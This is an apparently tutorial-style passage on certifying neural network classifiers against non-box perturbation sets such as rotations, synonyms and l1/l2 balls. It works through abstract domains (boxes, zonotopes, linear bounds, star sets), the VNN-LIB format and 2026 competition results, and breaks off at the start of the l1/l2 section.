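# Verifying neural networks against perturbation sets other than the l-infinity ball

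## What does it mean to be robust to an arbitrary set of changes?

A robustness certificate for a neural network is a mathematical proof that the network gives the same answer on every input in a specified set. The set usually contains an original input, such as a photograph, and altered versions that a person would describe the same way. Programs called verifiers search for these proofs. Most research on verifiers concerns the l-infinity ball, a set in which each number in the input may change independently by a small amount. Rotating a photograph, putting a sticker on an image or replacing a word with a synonym produces sets of other shapes, which a certificate for a small ball generally does not cover.

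The networks in question are mostly classifiers. A classifier is a function f that takes a list of n numbers and returns a score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. For an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the input is 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white), one for each pixel. An adversarial example is an input altered in a way that should not matter but that changes the class the network assigns. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) mentions that light vandalism of a stop sign can cause an autonomous vehicle to miss it.

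Testing can find adversarial examples but cannot show that there are none. A colour photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset consists of 3,072 integers from 0 to 255. If each integer may change by at most two, it can take up to five values, and the number of possible images has more than 2,100 digits. A verifier therefore has to reason about the whole set at once.

### The l-infinity ball

The l-infinity ball of radius ε around an input x contains every x′ in which no single number differs from the original by more than ε. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, work through a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two classes, 0 and 1, with scores s₀ and s₁:

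h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

s₀ = h₁ + h₂ + 0.5 and s₁ = 2h₁ − h₂ − 1

ReLU, the operation max(0, ·), is a common source of non-linearity in neural networks. At the point (0.3, 0.4) the scores are 1.2 and 0.4, so the network predicts class 0. The ball of radius 0.3 around this point is the square in which x₁ runs from 0 to 0.6 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.7. The margin between the scores, s₀ − s₁, equals 1.5 − h₁ + 2h₂. Within the square h₁ is at most 1.3 and h₂ is never negative, so the margin is at least 0.2 and the network predicts class 0 throughout. The network is not robust at radius 0.5, because the larger square contains (0.8, 0.9), where the scores are 2.2 and 2.4 and the network predicts class 1.

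The l-infinity ball is popular partly because it is convenient. A verifier cannot store infinitely many inputs, so it needs a shape with a finite description. The simplest is a box, which gives each coordinate a lower and an upper bound. As Albarghouthi shows, the l-infinity ball is already a box, with bounds xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε, so a box represents it exactly. Almost any other set must first be enclosed in a shape, which will usually contain inputs outside the set.

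*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks in which most input sets are l-infinity balls or other boxes. The competition's original file format could not express linear constraints on several variables at once. Its successor, which appeared in 2026, was meant to remove such limits.

The l-infinity ball is convenient, but it describes some changes poorly. Albarghouthi takes a handwritten 7 and adds a small white dot to the black background. The dot changes a few pixels from 0 to 1, so the ball around the original image needs a radius of 1 to contain the new one. But that ball contains every possible image, including an entirely black one, and no useful classifier should give them all the same label.

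### Perturbation functions

Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018), in *AI2*, used the term local robustness for the requirement that all samples in the neighbourhood of an input receive the same label. In the same year Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, stated the requirement for a neighbourhood of any shape. A perturbation function π assigns to each input x a perturbation set π(x), which describes an attacker's abilities: it contains everything into which the attacker can turn x. A network is π-robust around x if there is one class k such that

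class(f(x′)) = k for every x′ in π(x).

The l-infinity ball is one choice of π among many. Here it is beside three others:

- l-infinity ball: π(x) = {x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i}
- rotation by up to 10 degrees: π(x) = {R_θ(x) : −10° ≤ θ ≤ 10°}, where R_θ turns the image by the angle θ and recalculates the pixels
- a change to at most two pixels of a greyscale image: π(x) = {x′ in [0, 1]ⁿ : x′ᵢ ≠ xᵢ for at most two values of i}
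- synonyms: π(x) = {x′ : x′ᵢ is in S(xᵢ) for every i}, where S(xᵢ) lists the i-th word of the sentence and its permitted replacements

These sets have very different shapes. The rotations of an MNIST digit form a curve in a space of 784 dimensions, because a single number, the angle, determines all the pixels. The two-pixel changes form 306,936 squares, one for each pair of pixels, which all meet at the original image. The synonym set is finite but grows exponentially with the length of the sentence, so twenty words with five options each give about 95 trillion sentences. These sets also don't contain all the points between their members. For example, the average of two rotated digits looks like a double exposure and is generally not a rotation of the original digit.

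The definition requires a network to assign the same class to every allowed version of an input, but that class does not have to be correct. For example, a network that labels every picture "cat" is π-robust for every π. Robustness should therefore be measured together with correctness, and certified accuracy, discussed below, combines the two.

The definition also doesn't help anyone choose π. A developer may want an image classifier to withstand changes in brightness, contrast, white balance and orientation, but can rarely write down every change that matters. Albarghouthi is among those who consider specification harder than verification. A proof covers only the set that somebody wrote down, so it guarantees nothing about changes that occur in practice but were left out of that set.

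### Sound approximation

If π(x) lies inside a larger set, a proof for the larger set also covers π(x). Verifiers use this rule at the input and again at the output. Write f(π(x)) for the set of all score lists that the network produces on π(x). A set A(x) is a sound approximation of it if

f(π(x)) ⊆ A(x).

If class k has the highest score at every point of A(x), the network is π-robust around x. Otherwise, the check is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the points where k does not have the highest score.

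The usual way to build A(x) is abstract interpretation, a method that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing ordinary computer programs. It starts with an abstract domain, a family of shapes with finite descriptions, such as all boxes. The concretisation function γ takes a shape a and returns the set γ(a) of points inside it. The abstraction function α takes a set S and returns a shape that contains it, so S ⊆ γ(α(S)). For example, the smallest box around the points (0, 1) and (3, −9) has the bounds [0, 3] and [−9, 1], so it also contains (1, 0), which was not in the original set.

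The network's operations then have to act on shapes instead of points. An abstract transformer G for an operation g maps each shape a to a shape G(a) that encloses every possible result:

g(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(G(a)).

Such rules are short for boxes. For the sum of two numbers in [l, u] and [l′, u′], the transformer returns [l + l′, u + u′]. For ReLU, it returns [max(0, l), max(0, u)], because ReLU never decreases as its input grows.

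Transformers compose, which is why the method extends to deep networks. Suppose that a second operation h, with transformer H, follows g. Then

h(g(γ(a))) ⊆ h(γ(G(a))), because G is sound for g, and

h(γ(G(a))) ⊆ γ(H(G(a))), because H is sound for h.

G followed by H is therefore a sound transformer for g followed by h. Composing the transformers for every layer in this way gives a transformer F for the whole network, and A(x) = γ(F(α(π(x)))).

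The perturbation function appears only once in this formula, in the first step, so anyone who can enclose a new perturbation set in a suitable shape can pass that shape to an existing verifier without changing the rest of the method. A second option is to treat the alteration as an additional layer in front of the network. For a rotation, the verifier would start from the interval of angles, which a box represents exactly, and apply a transformer for the rotation before the classifier's layers. Somebody still has to design that transformer. Composing transformers also preserves soundness but can lose precision. Singh and colleagues point out that combining the best possible transformers for two operations may not give the best transformer for the combined operation.

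### Where a proof can fail

When a verifier fails to prove robustness, there are three possible reasons, and the small network above can illustrate all of them.

The network may not be robust. The l-infinity ball of radius 0.5 around (0.3, 0.4) contains the point (0.8, 0.9), which the network misclassifies. A better verifier will not help. The remedy is a different network, or a smaller perturbation set if the original was unnecessarily large.

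The enclosure of the input set may be too loose. Suppose an attacker can only transfer an amount from one input to the other, so that π(x) consists of the points (0.3 + t, 0.4 − t) with t between −0.5 and 0.5. The sum x₁ + x₂ is then always 0.7, the margin never falls below 0.8, and the network is robust. But the smallest box around this line segment is the same ball of radius 0.5 as before, which contains (0.8, 0.9). No verifier that starts from this box can succeed, however precise its later steps are, because the network is not robust on the whole box. The verifier needs a tighter shape, or it has to split the range of t into parts and enclose each separately.

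This kind of loss occurs in practice. In one benchmark in the 2026 competition, an indoor camera moves along one axis or turns about another. The motions are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A single number describes the motion, but the verifier receives a separate lower and upper bound for each of 5,376 pixel values, as Ladner and colleagues describe. The resulting box includes images in which one pixel has its value from one end of the motion and its neighbour has its value from the other end.

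The third possibility is that the verifier loses precision inside the network. This happens with the ball of radius 0.3, which a box represents exactly and on which the network is robust. Interval arithmetic gives [0.1, 1.3] for h₁ and [0, 0.5] for h₂, which give [0.6, 2.3] for s₀ and [−1.3, 1.6] for s₁. The two score intervals overlap, so comparing them doesn't prove robustness. The lower bound on s₀ uses h₁ = 0.1 and the upper bound on s₁ uses h₁ = 1.3, but no single input gives h₁ both values. With a radius of 0.1, the score intervals are narrow enough not to overlap, and the same method proves robustness.

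In this network, bounding the margin as one expression fixes the problem, as the hand calculation showed. In a deep network, the verifier has to track relations between neurons through many layers, which boxes cannot do. Singh and colleagues obtain a lower bound of 0.11 on the margin with zonotopes, which keep some linear relations between coordinates. They obtain 0.2 with linear bound propagation, which bounds each neuron by linear functions of earlier ones. Both bounds are positive, so both methods prove the property that the interval comparison could not prove.

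A failed proof does not show which of the three caused the failure. A misclassified point inside π(x) shows that the network is not robust. A misclassified point in the enclosing shape but outside π(x) shows only that the enclosure is too loose for a proof. If a search finds neither kind of point, the cause remains unknown.

### Soundness and completeness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines the two main properties of a verifier, soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if the network is robust whenever the verifier answers "true", and complete if it answers "true" whenever the network is robust. Either property is easy to obtain alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A program that searches for adversarial examples and answers "true" whenever it finds none is complete, because it never rejects a robust network, but it can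 also answer "true" for a network that isn't robust.

Verifiers based on a single pass of abstract interpretation are sound but incomplete. To make them complete where possible, researchers add a search that splits the problem into smaller cases until each one has a proof or a counterexample. This search adds running time. For feedforward ReLU networks the problem is decidable but NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, and in practice even complete verifiers run with a time limit.

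A verifier's completeness applies only to the set it receives, which may be larger than π(x) when π(x) is not an l-infinity ball. For example, a complete verifier that receives the box around the transfer attack above will, given enough time, return a counterexample such as (0.8, 0.9). This point is a valid counterexample for the box, but the attack cannot produce it. Somebody therefore has to check that a counterexample belongs to π(x) before drawing any conclusion about the network.

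A sound verifier's proof may not hold for the deployed network. The proof assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers, but the deployed network rounds its results, which makes the order of operations matter. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect details of their environment, such as the order of operations, and change their behaviour in response, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. These networks were deliberate attacks, so they do not show that ordinary networks often violate their certificates.

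Programming errors are a more ordinary threat. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, and it includes a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. In its main track in 2026, eight of the thirteen tools still had at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. Among those eight, the count of such results ranged from one for the winner, α,β-CROWN, to 955 for an early prototype with a known bug.

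### Certified accuracy

Researchers usually summarise a network's robustness in one figure, certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust. This figure depends on the network, the perturbation function and the verifier. It also depends on the denominator, which is normally the whole test set, including inputs that the network misclassifies even without any change. A network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust, but its certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set is only 10 per cent because the set has ten classes of equal size.

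Ladner and colleagues report results for a convolutional network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with an l-infinity ball of radius 2/255. The network classifies 83.54 per cent of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, certifies 66.04 per cent of all 10,000. As a share of only the correctly classified images, that is 79 per cent. Readers therefore need to know which denominator each paper uses before comparing results.

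The choice of test inputs has a similar effect. The organisers of a competition benchmark on vision transformers, a type of image network, removed images on which an attack succeeded and images that a basic method could already verify. The share of the remaining images that a tool solves therefore measures how well the tool handles hard cases, not the network's certified accuracy.

Timeouts also lower certified accuracy, because it counts an undecided image as a failure. In the example above, the verifier timed out on 6.58 per cent of the images, so the share that is both correct and robust lies between 66.04 and 72.62 per cent. A wider version of the same network has a lower certified accuracy, 60.28 per cent, but the verifier timed out on 14.33 per cent of the images, so the true share lies between 60.28 and 74.61 per cent. The wider network may therefore be the more robust of the two,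 with a lower certified accuracy only because it is harder to verify.

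## How can a verifier represent a set that is not a box?

A box bounds each coordinate separately, so it does not capture how the coordinates change together. It therefore failed on the transfer attack, in which one input rises by exactly as much as the other falls. Other shapes capture some of this information but take longer to compute with.

A line segment is enough to compare the representations. On the segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0), the coordinates of every point add up to 1, so a network whose margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 has a margin of 0.5 throughout and is robust. Real perturbation sets can also be segments. If an attacker may brighten or darken a photograph by adding the same amount to every pixel, and no pixel reaches the end of its range, the altered photographs form a segment in the space of all images.

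### Boxes

A box can be stored as a centre c and a radius rᵢ for each coordinate. The lowest value of a linear function w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ over the box is

w·c − Σᵢ |wᵢ| rᵢ,

because every coordinate is free to move in whichever direction lowers the sum. The smallest box around the segment has centre (0.5, 0.5) and both radii equal to 0.5. The lowest margin in this box is 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, at the point (0, 0). That point is not on the segment, but the box contains it, so the proof fails.

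Boxes take little computation to propagate through a network. An affine layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a vector b. For an input box with centre c and radii r, the verifier computes an output box with centre Wc + b and radii |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. This takes about 2p² multiplications for a layer of p neurons. Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, give the complexity of L applications of such a layer as O(Lp²), so it grows in proportion to Lp².

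### Zonotopes

A zonotope consists of a centre plus multiples of fixed vectors called generators. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, write the generators as the columns g₁, …, gₖ of a matrix G and define the zonotope as

{c + Ge : −1 ≤ eⱼ ≤ 1 for every j}.

The numbers eⱼ are error terms, and a single error term can move many coordinates at once. The segment is a zonotope with centre (0.5, 0.5) and one generator, (0.5, −0.5):

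x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e and x₂ = 0.5 − 0.5e.

Setting e to −1 gives (0, 1), and setting it to 1 gives (1, 0). In the margin x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 the two error terms cancel, which leaves exactly 0.5. For any linear function, the minimum over a zonotope is

w·c − Σⱼ |w·gⱼ|.

A box is also a zonotope, with a separate generator for each coordinate. For the box around the segment, the generators are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), and the formula gives −0.5 again. The gain comes entirely from using one shared error term instead of two independent ones.

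Affine layers lose no precision, because the result is again a zonotope, with centre Wc + b and generators WG. ReLU does lose precision, and the usual rule for handling it comes from DeepZ, a verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues presented in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018). Suppose that the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is positive, the output is z, and if u is at most zero, the output is 0, so both cases are exact. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, and DeepZ encloses the graph of the ReLU between two parallel lines of slope λ.

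The strip should be as small as possible. For slopes up to u/(u − l) its area is (1 − λ)u(u − l), which shrinks as λ grows. For steeper slopes the area is −λl(u − l), which grows with λ. The smallest strip therefore has slope λ = u/(u − l), and the output becomes

λz + μ + μe′, with μ = −ul / (2(u − l)),

where e′ is a new error term between −1 and 1.

The choice of strip affects how tight the output range is. Athavale and colleagues work through an example network whose output is max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂), where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The true outputs run from 0 to 2. Their zonotope gives the range 0 to 3, no better than interval arithmetic, because in this example they give the unstable neuron an error term twice as large as DeepZ's formula does. DeepZ's formula gives the range 0 to 2.5.

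Every unstable neuron adds an error term, which is a new column in the matrix G. Each layer can add up to p columns, so at layer ℓ the verifier multiplies a p × p matrix by one with up to about ℓp columns, which takes on the order of ℓp³ operations. Summing over L layers gives O(L²p³), as Müller and colleagues state. Larger perturbation sets make more neurons unstable, and Singh and colleagues found that DeepZ's running time rose with ε for this reason. DeepZ took an average of 133 seconds per image on a network with 88,500 hidden units and an l-infinity ball of radius 0.1.

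Müller and colleagues point out that deciding whether one zonotope contains another is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A robustness proof for an ordinary feedforward network only has to minimise the margin over the final zonotope, which is much easier.

"Exact" here means exact in real arithmetic. DeepZ stores each coefficient as an interval and rounds outwards to allow for rounding errors, but Szász and colleagues conclude that verification with zonotopes or interval arithmetic is not sound in general for networks as deployed.

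### Hybrid zonotopes

Few real perturbation sets are segments. Suppose an attacker first moves the input along the segment and then changes each coordinate independently by up to 0.1. If the input has two coordinates, a zonotope can represent the resulting set exactly with two extra generators, one for each coordinate. But an MNIST image needs 784 extra generators of 784 numbers each, and nearly all of those numbers are zero.

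A hybrid zonotope stores the independent errors as a list of radii instead:

xᵢ = cᵢ + rᵢdᵢ + (Ge)ᵢ, with every dᵢ and eⱼ between −1 and 1.

Its minimum combines the two earlier formulas:

w·c − Σᵢ |wᵢ| rᵢ − Σⱼ |w·gⱼ|.

For the thickened segment, the lowest margin is 1 − 0.2 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the network is still robust, and the bound is exact.

The saving lasts only while the radii are stored as a list. At an affine layer, a verifier can compute the new radii as |W|r, which takes no more computation than for a box but discards the relations that the layer creates between the outputs. It can also turn the radii into ordinary generators, which is exact but brings back the large matrix. The CH-Zonotope of Müller and colleagues, designed for networks that apply one layer repeatedly, keeps its size constant through such steps. The multi-norm zonotope, a different extension, bounds the l1 or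 l2 norm of a whole group of error terms.

### Linear bounds

DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues published in 2019, and the closely related CROWN work differently. They don't carry a shape through the network. For each neuron they construct one linear function that is never above its value and another that is never below it. For an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u, the two functions are

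αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The lines need not be parallel, so linear bounds are more flexible than DeepZ's strip. With z between −1 and 1, the lower edge of the strip is 0.5z, which falls to −0.5 even though a ReLU is never negative. Linear bounds can avoid this by setting the slope α to 0. Ladner and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN adjusts such slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound.

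To bound the margin, the verifier starts from its formula and repeatedly replaces each neuron by its lower or upper function, depending on the sign of its coefficient. After the last replacement only the network's inputs remain:

margin ≥ a·x + d for every x in the input set.

The verifier still needs the minimum of a·x over the input set. For boxes and zonotopes, the formulas above give this minimum. For a finite set, the verifier can evaluate a·x at every member. For a segment, it only needs to check the two endpoints, because a linear function on a segment reaches its minimum at an endpoint. In the running example, where a = (1, 1) and d = −0.5, both endpoints give 0.5, so the proof succeeds. If the exact minimum is hard to find, the verifier can use any lower bound and the method stays sound.

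Linear bound propagation therefore applies to every set over which a verifier can minimise and maximise a linear function. The verifier has to use the set at every layer, not only in the last step, because the bounds l and u of each ReLU also come from minimising and maximising linear functions. Suppose the network in the example had a hidden neuron with input z = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. On the segment, l and u both equal 0.5, so the neuron is stable and its output is exactly 0.5. A verifier that calculated l and u from the surrounding box would get −0.5 and 1.5, treat the neuron as unstable and allow outputs of up to 0.75 at the same points.

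The repeated replacement makes the method slow, because bounding the ℓ-th layer requires up to ℓ matrix products on the way back to the input. The total complexity is again O(L²p³). Müller and colleagues describe linear bounds as typically more precise than zonotopes at the same theoretical complexity, but measured running times can differ greatly. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) reports a test of 750,000 queries on an MNIST network in which DeepPoly was about eight times slower than DeepZ and nine and a half times slower than boxes, so DeepZ was only about 18 per cent slower than boxes.

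A verifier's run time depends as much on the program as on the shape used to represent the set. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports run times for DeepPoly and DeepZ in the same two tools, IVAN and Scepter, on two configurations. DeepPoly took more than eight times as long as DeepZ in IVAN, but less than twice as long in Scepter.

### The limit of the convex hull

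Linear bounds have a weakness that more computation on the same input set cannot remove. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. Any point y in the hull is a weighted average of points in the set, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The function's value a·y is then the same weighted average of its values at those points, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. Because the hull contains the set, the minimum over the hull also cannot be higher than the minimum over the set.

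Linear bound propagation uses the input set only to compute such minima and maxima, so it gives identical results for a set and its hull. Any proof it finds covers the whole hull, so it cannot verify the set if the network gives a wrong answer anywhere in the hull.

This can defeat the method on a robust network. Let the perturbation set contain only the two points (0, 1) and (1, 0), and let the margin be |x₁ − x₂| − 0.5, which a network can compute as

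max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁) − 0.5.

The margin is 0.5 at both points, so the network is robust on the set. The hull is the segment between them, and at its midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), the margin is −0.5. A verifier that relies on the hull therefore cannot prove robustness, even with better slopes for the ReLUs. Splitting the problem by the sign of x₁ − x₂ does not help if each half still relies on the hull, because the difference is zero at the midpoint and both halves include it.

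Boxes and zonotopes are also convex, so they have the same weakness, and it is usually worse because they tend to contain more than the hull. How much this matters depends on the network. The hull of a set of rotated digits contains the double exposures mentioned earlier, which a classifier may or may not label correctly. If it does, including them does no harm, and the verifier proves more than it needed to. For the set of few-pixel changes, researchers have worked out the exact hull, so a verifier can at least avoid including points outside it.

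### Unions of shapes

A verifier can cover the perturbation set with several shapes and verify each one separately. If every proof succeeds, the network is robust on the whole set. For example, the set {(0, 1), (1, 0)} contains two points, so the verifier only has to evaluate the network at each.

Unions also make coarse shapes more useful. Divide the original segment into k equal parts and put a box around each. In every box the lowest value of x₁ + x₂ is 1 − 1/k, so the margin x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is at least

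0.5 − 1/k.

One box gives −0.5 and two give 0, neither of which is enough. Three boxes give about 0.17, which is enough to prove what a single zonotope proved. Using k shapes takes k times as much work, and the number of shapes grows quickly with the number of parameters. A transformation with four parameters, each divided into ten ranges, needs 10,000 shapes.

When keeping a union would take too much time or memory, a verifier may replace it with a single enclosing shape, called a join. In the box domain, the join of the points (0, 1) and (1, 0) is the entire unit square. AI2, the earlier verifier of Gehr and colleagues, used joins of zonotopes to handle ReLU, and Singh and colleagues blame this for much of its slowness and imprecision. Unions can also arise inside the network. A line segment of inputs bends wherever a ReLU's input changes sign, so it becomes a chain of shorter segments.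 This representation is useful for sets defined by generative models.

### Star sets and polynomial zonotopes

Zonotopes are symmetric about their centre, and many sets are not. The triangle with corners (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) has the running example's segment as one side, and every zonotope that contains it also contains other points. A star set can represent it exactly. It has the form

{c + Va : Pa ≤ q},

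so the coefficients a may satisfy any system of linear inequalities instead of each lying between −1 and 1. For the triangle, c is (1, 1), the columns of V are (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the constraints are a₁ ≥ 0, a₂ ≥ 0 and a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1.

Star sets can also handle ReLU exactly. At an unstable neuron, the verifier splits the star into the part where z is positive and the part where it is not, and adds one inequality to each. The number of stars can therefore double at every unstable neuron. According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, can use this exact analysis to construct the complete set of inputs that violate a property. It first tries approximations that require less computation.

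With the added inequalities, a formula no longer gives the minimum of a linear function, so the verifier has to solve a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, for each bound. Constrained zonotopes, which add linear constraints on a zonotope's error terms, have the same trade-off. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) describes them as tighter than ordinary zonotopes but requiring more computation because of the solver.

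Unlike these shapes, which are all convex, a polynomial zonotope can be non-convex because it allows powers and products of the error terms. For example, the points (e, e²) with e between −1 and 1 form a piece of a parabola, which a polynomial zonotope represents exactly. A zonotope would treat e² as a separate error term and enclose the curve in a rectangle. *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2026) uses a matrix version to enclose the manufacturing variations of analog circuits. Affine maps and sums remain efficient in this form, but the final check is harder because the verifier has to minimise a polynomial. It can replace the polynomial with a simpler lower bound or divide the range of e, but both bring back some of the computation or imprecision that the curved shape avoided.

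### Enclosing the set or adding layers

A verifier can start from a shape that encloses the transformed inputs, or it can treat the transformation as extra layers in front of the network. The DeepPoly paper illustrates enclosure with MNIST digits. For both an l-infinity ball and a rotation, it shows a darkest and a brightest version of the image, which together define a box.

In the running example, one extra layer is enough. It maps a parameter s between 0 and 1 to (s, 1 − s). In parameter space, the perturbation set is the interval [0, 1], which a box represents exactly. Linear bounds carried back to s give a margin of s + (1 − s) − 0.5 = 0.5. But interval arithmetic gives each output the range [0, 1], which recreates the unit square and the bound of −0.5. Extra layers therefore help only when the verifier tracks how their outputs depend on the parameters.

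Every zonotope fits this pattern, because applying one affine layer, with weights G and bias c, to the box of error terms produces it. Anyone whose verifier accepts only boxes can therefore verify a network on a zonotope by adding that layer to the start of the network file. For zonotopes, the two approaches amount to the same calculation.

They differ for curved sets. Replace the segment by a quarter circle with the same endpoints, consisting of the points (sin θ, cos θ) with θ between 0 and π/2. Both functions lie above the straight lines that join their endpoints:

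sin θ ≥ 2θ/π and cos θ ≥ 1 − 2θ/π.

The angle cancels in the sum x₁ + x₂, so the minimum margin is exactly 0.5. A verifier with linear bounds for sine and cosine can find this proof from the interval of angles alone. Enclosing the arc in a zonotope, in this case a rectangle with two sides parallel to the segment, would also give this result, but it would require constructing the rectangle and proving that it contains the arc.

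Adding layers also helps when the verifier finds a counterexample. A counterexample in parameter space is an actual angle or shift, so the attacker can produce it (apart from rounding errors), whereas a point in an enclosing shape may not be a transformed image. Splitting is also easier, because dividing the range of one angle into 100 parts gives 100 cases, while halving each of 784 pixel ranges gives 2⁷⁸⁴.

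However, the verifier must support every operation in the transformation, and the approximation errors of successive operations add up. An enclosure designed for the transformation as a whole can avoid some of that error. A verifier can also combine the approaches by bounding each pixel between linear functions of the angle and using those functions as the extra layer. The angle then remains a parameter, and independent error terms account for the curvature.

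The 2026 competition includes benchmarks of both kinds. The text benchmark safeNLP uses enclosing boxes, as do the camera motions described earlier. It converts altered versions of a sentence into vectors of 30 numbers and gives the verifier the smallest box that contains them all. A benchmark with synthetic road scenes instead puts an image generator in front of the network that evaluates the image. The images have up to 64 × 64 pixels, but the verifier starts from only five numbers: a distance and four that control the surroundings.

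### What current tools accept

The shape a tool uses internally may differ from the input sets it accepts. The descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected from the competitors in 2026 mention almost every shape discussed so far.

| Tool | Shapes or bounds used internally | Main-track score |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds | 2344.0 |
| Vibecheck | linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets | 2278.6 |
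| PyRAT | several kinds of zonotope | 1813.6 |
| NNV | star sets, with zonotopes as a first filter | 1149.5 |
| CORA | zonotopes | 1055.5 |
| n2v | star sets, zonotopes, boxes | 984.5 |
| SuperSimple | linear bounds, without splitting | 665.3 |
| nnenum | star sets | 489.3 |
| Agate | boxes, with splitting of the input set | 0 |

The scores do not compare the shapes fairly, because tools entered different numbers of benchmarks, wrong results carried heavy penalties, and Agate's score reflects a bug in an early prototype. α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple both rely on linear bounds, so the gap between their scores also shows how much splitting and engineering contribute.

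The competition's tools read their input sets from files in a common format, VNN-LIB. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls it the de facto standard and describes its first version as a subset of a logic for linear arithmetic on real numbers. A file describes a counterexample to the property, so whoever writes it has to negate the property by hand. For the running example, the file would describe a point on the segment where x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 ≤ 0, and the network is robust if no such point exists.

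The competition accepts a union of boxes as an input set, because the constraints on the inputs may combine alternatives. Sources disagree about what else version 1.0 of VNN-LIB allowed. Ladner and colleagues write that it could not express linear constraints. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, write that both versions offer the same comparisons and arithmetic operations. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, and tools implemented incompatible variants of it, so what it allowed may have depended on the tool.

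Benchmark authors worked around the limits by changing the network. One group's property compared the outputs with a linear function of the inputs, so they added a connection that copies the inputs to the output. Another group, working on a power grid, built sines and cosines into the network because the format has no trigonometric functions. The SAT ReLU benchmark needs inputs that are all either 0 or 1, a set that is far from convex. Its formal input set is a box that allows every value between 0 and 1, but the network has a second output that is positive whenever an input is not 0 or 1. A counterexample counts only if that output is at most zero, so the verifier has to derive the real restriction by analysing the network. *DNNV* (2021) presents a framework that automates some rewriting of this kind by reducing richer properties to forms that existing verifiers accept.

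*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version in December 2025, in time for the 2026 competition. Its grammar lets users add, subtract and multiply variables, compare the results, and combine the comparisons with "and" and "or". The segment can therefore be written as x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 1. An l2 ball is also easy to write, because squares are products. A rotation still has no direct description, since the grammar lacks sine and cosine.

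Version 2.0 also allows several networks in one specification file. A user can declare the transformation and the classifier as separate networks, which leaves the classifier's file unchanged, and require the output of the first to equal the input of the second. Roy and colleagues object to the older practice of merging networks into one file before verification, because the merged file is not the one that people deploy.

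A verifier may not support every set that the format can express. The standard defines named subsets of the language and a way for verifiers to report which ones they support. All 24 benchmarks in the competition's main track were also available in version 1.0, and tools fell back on those older files when they encountered a construct they did not support. The main track therefore only weakly tested support for the new kinds of input set. Four benchmarks in the second track existed only in version 2.0, and that track's ranking includes only six tools.

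Rounding causes another problem for thin sets such as the segment. A point that a computer calculates as lying on the segment can fail the condition x₁ + x₂ = 1, because its stored coordinates may add up to slightly more or less than 1. Since 2026 the competition has checked the inputs of a counterexample against the specification with no tolerance, so a point just beside the segment doesn't count. Version 2.0 lets users declare whether the numbers in a file are floating-point numbers or real numbers. If they choose real numbers, the tool is allowed to ignore rounding, so its answer may be wrong for the network as it actually runs.

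## How are l1 and l2 perturbations certified?

A verifier based on linear bounds can handle any input set over which it can minimise a linear function, and for l1 and l2 balls a short formula gives that minimum. The l1 norm of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to all entries. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is the Euclidean length. Both balls therefore limit the total change instead of each entry separately. An attacker limited to an l1 change of 0.1 can put it all on one pixel or spread it over the whole image.

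### The minimum over a ball

The altered input is x = x₀ + δ, where x₀ is the original. Then w·x = w·x₀ + w·δ, so the verifier needs the lowest possible value of w·δ.

For the l1 ball,

w·δ ≥ −maxᵢ |wᵢ| · Σᵢ |δᵢ| ≥ −ε maxᵢ |wᵢ|.

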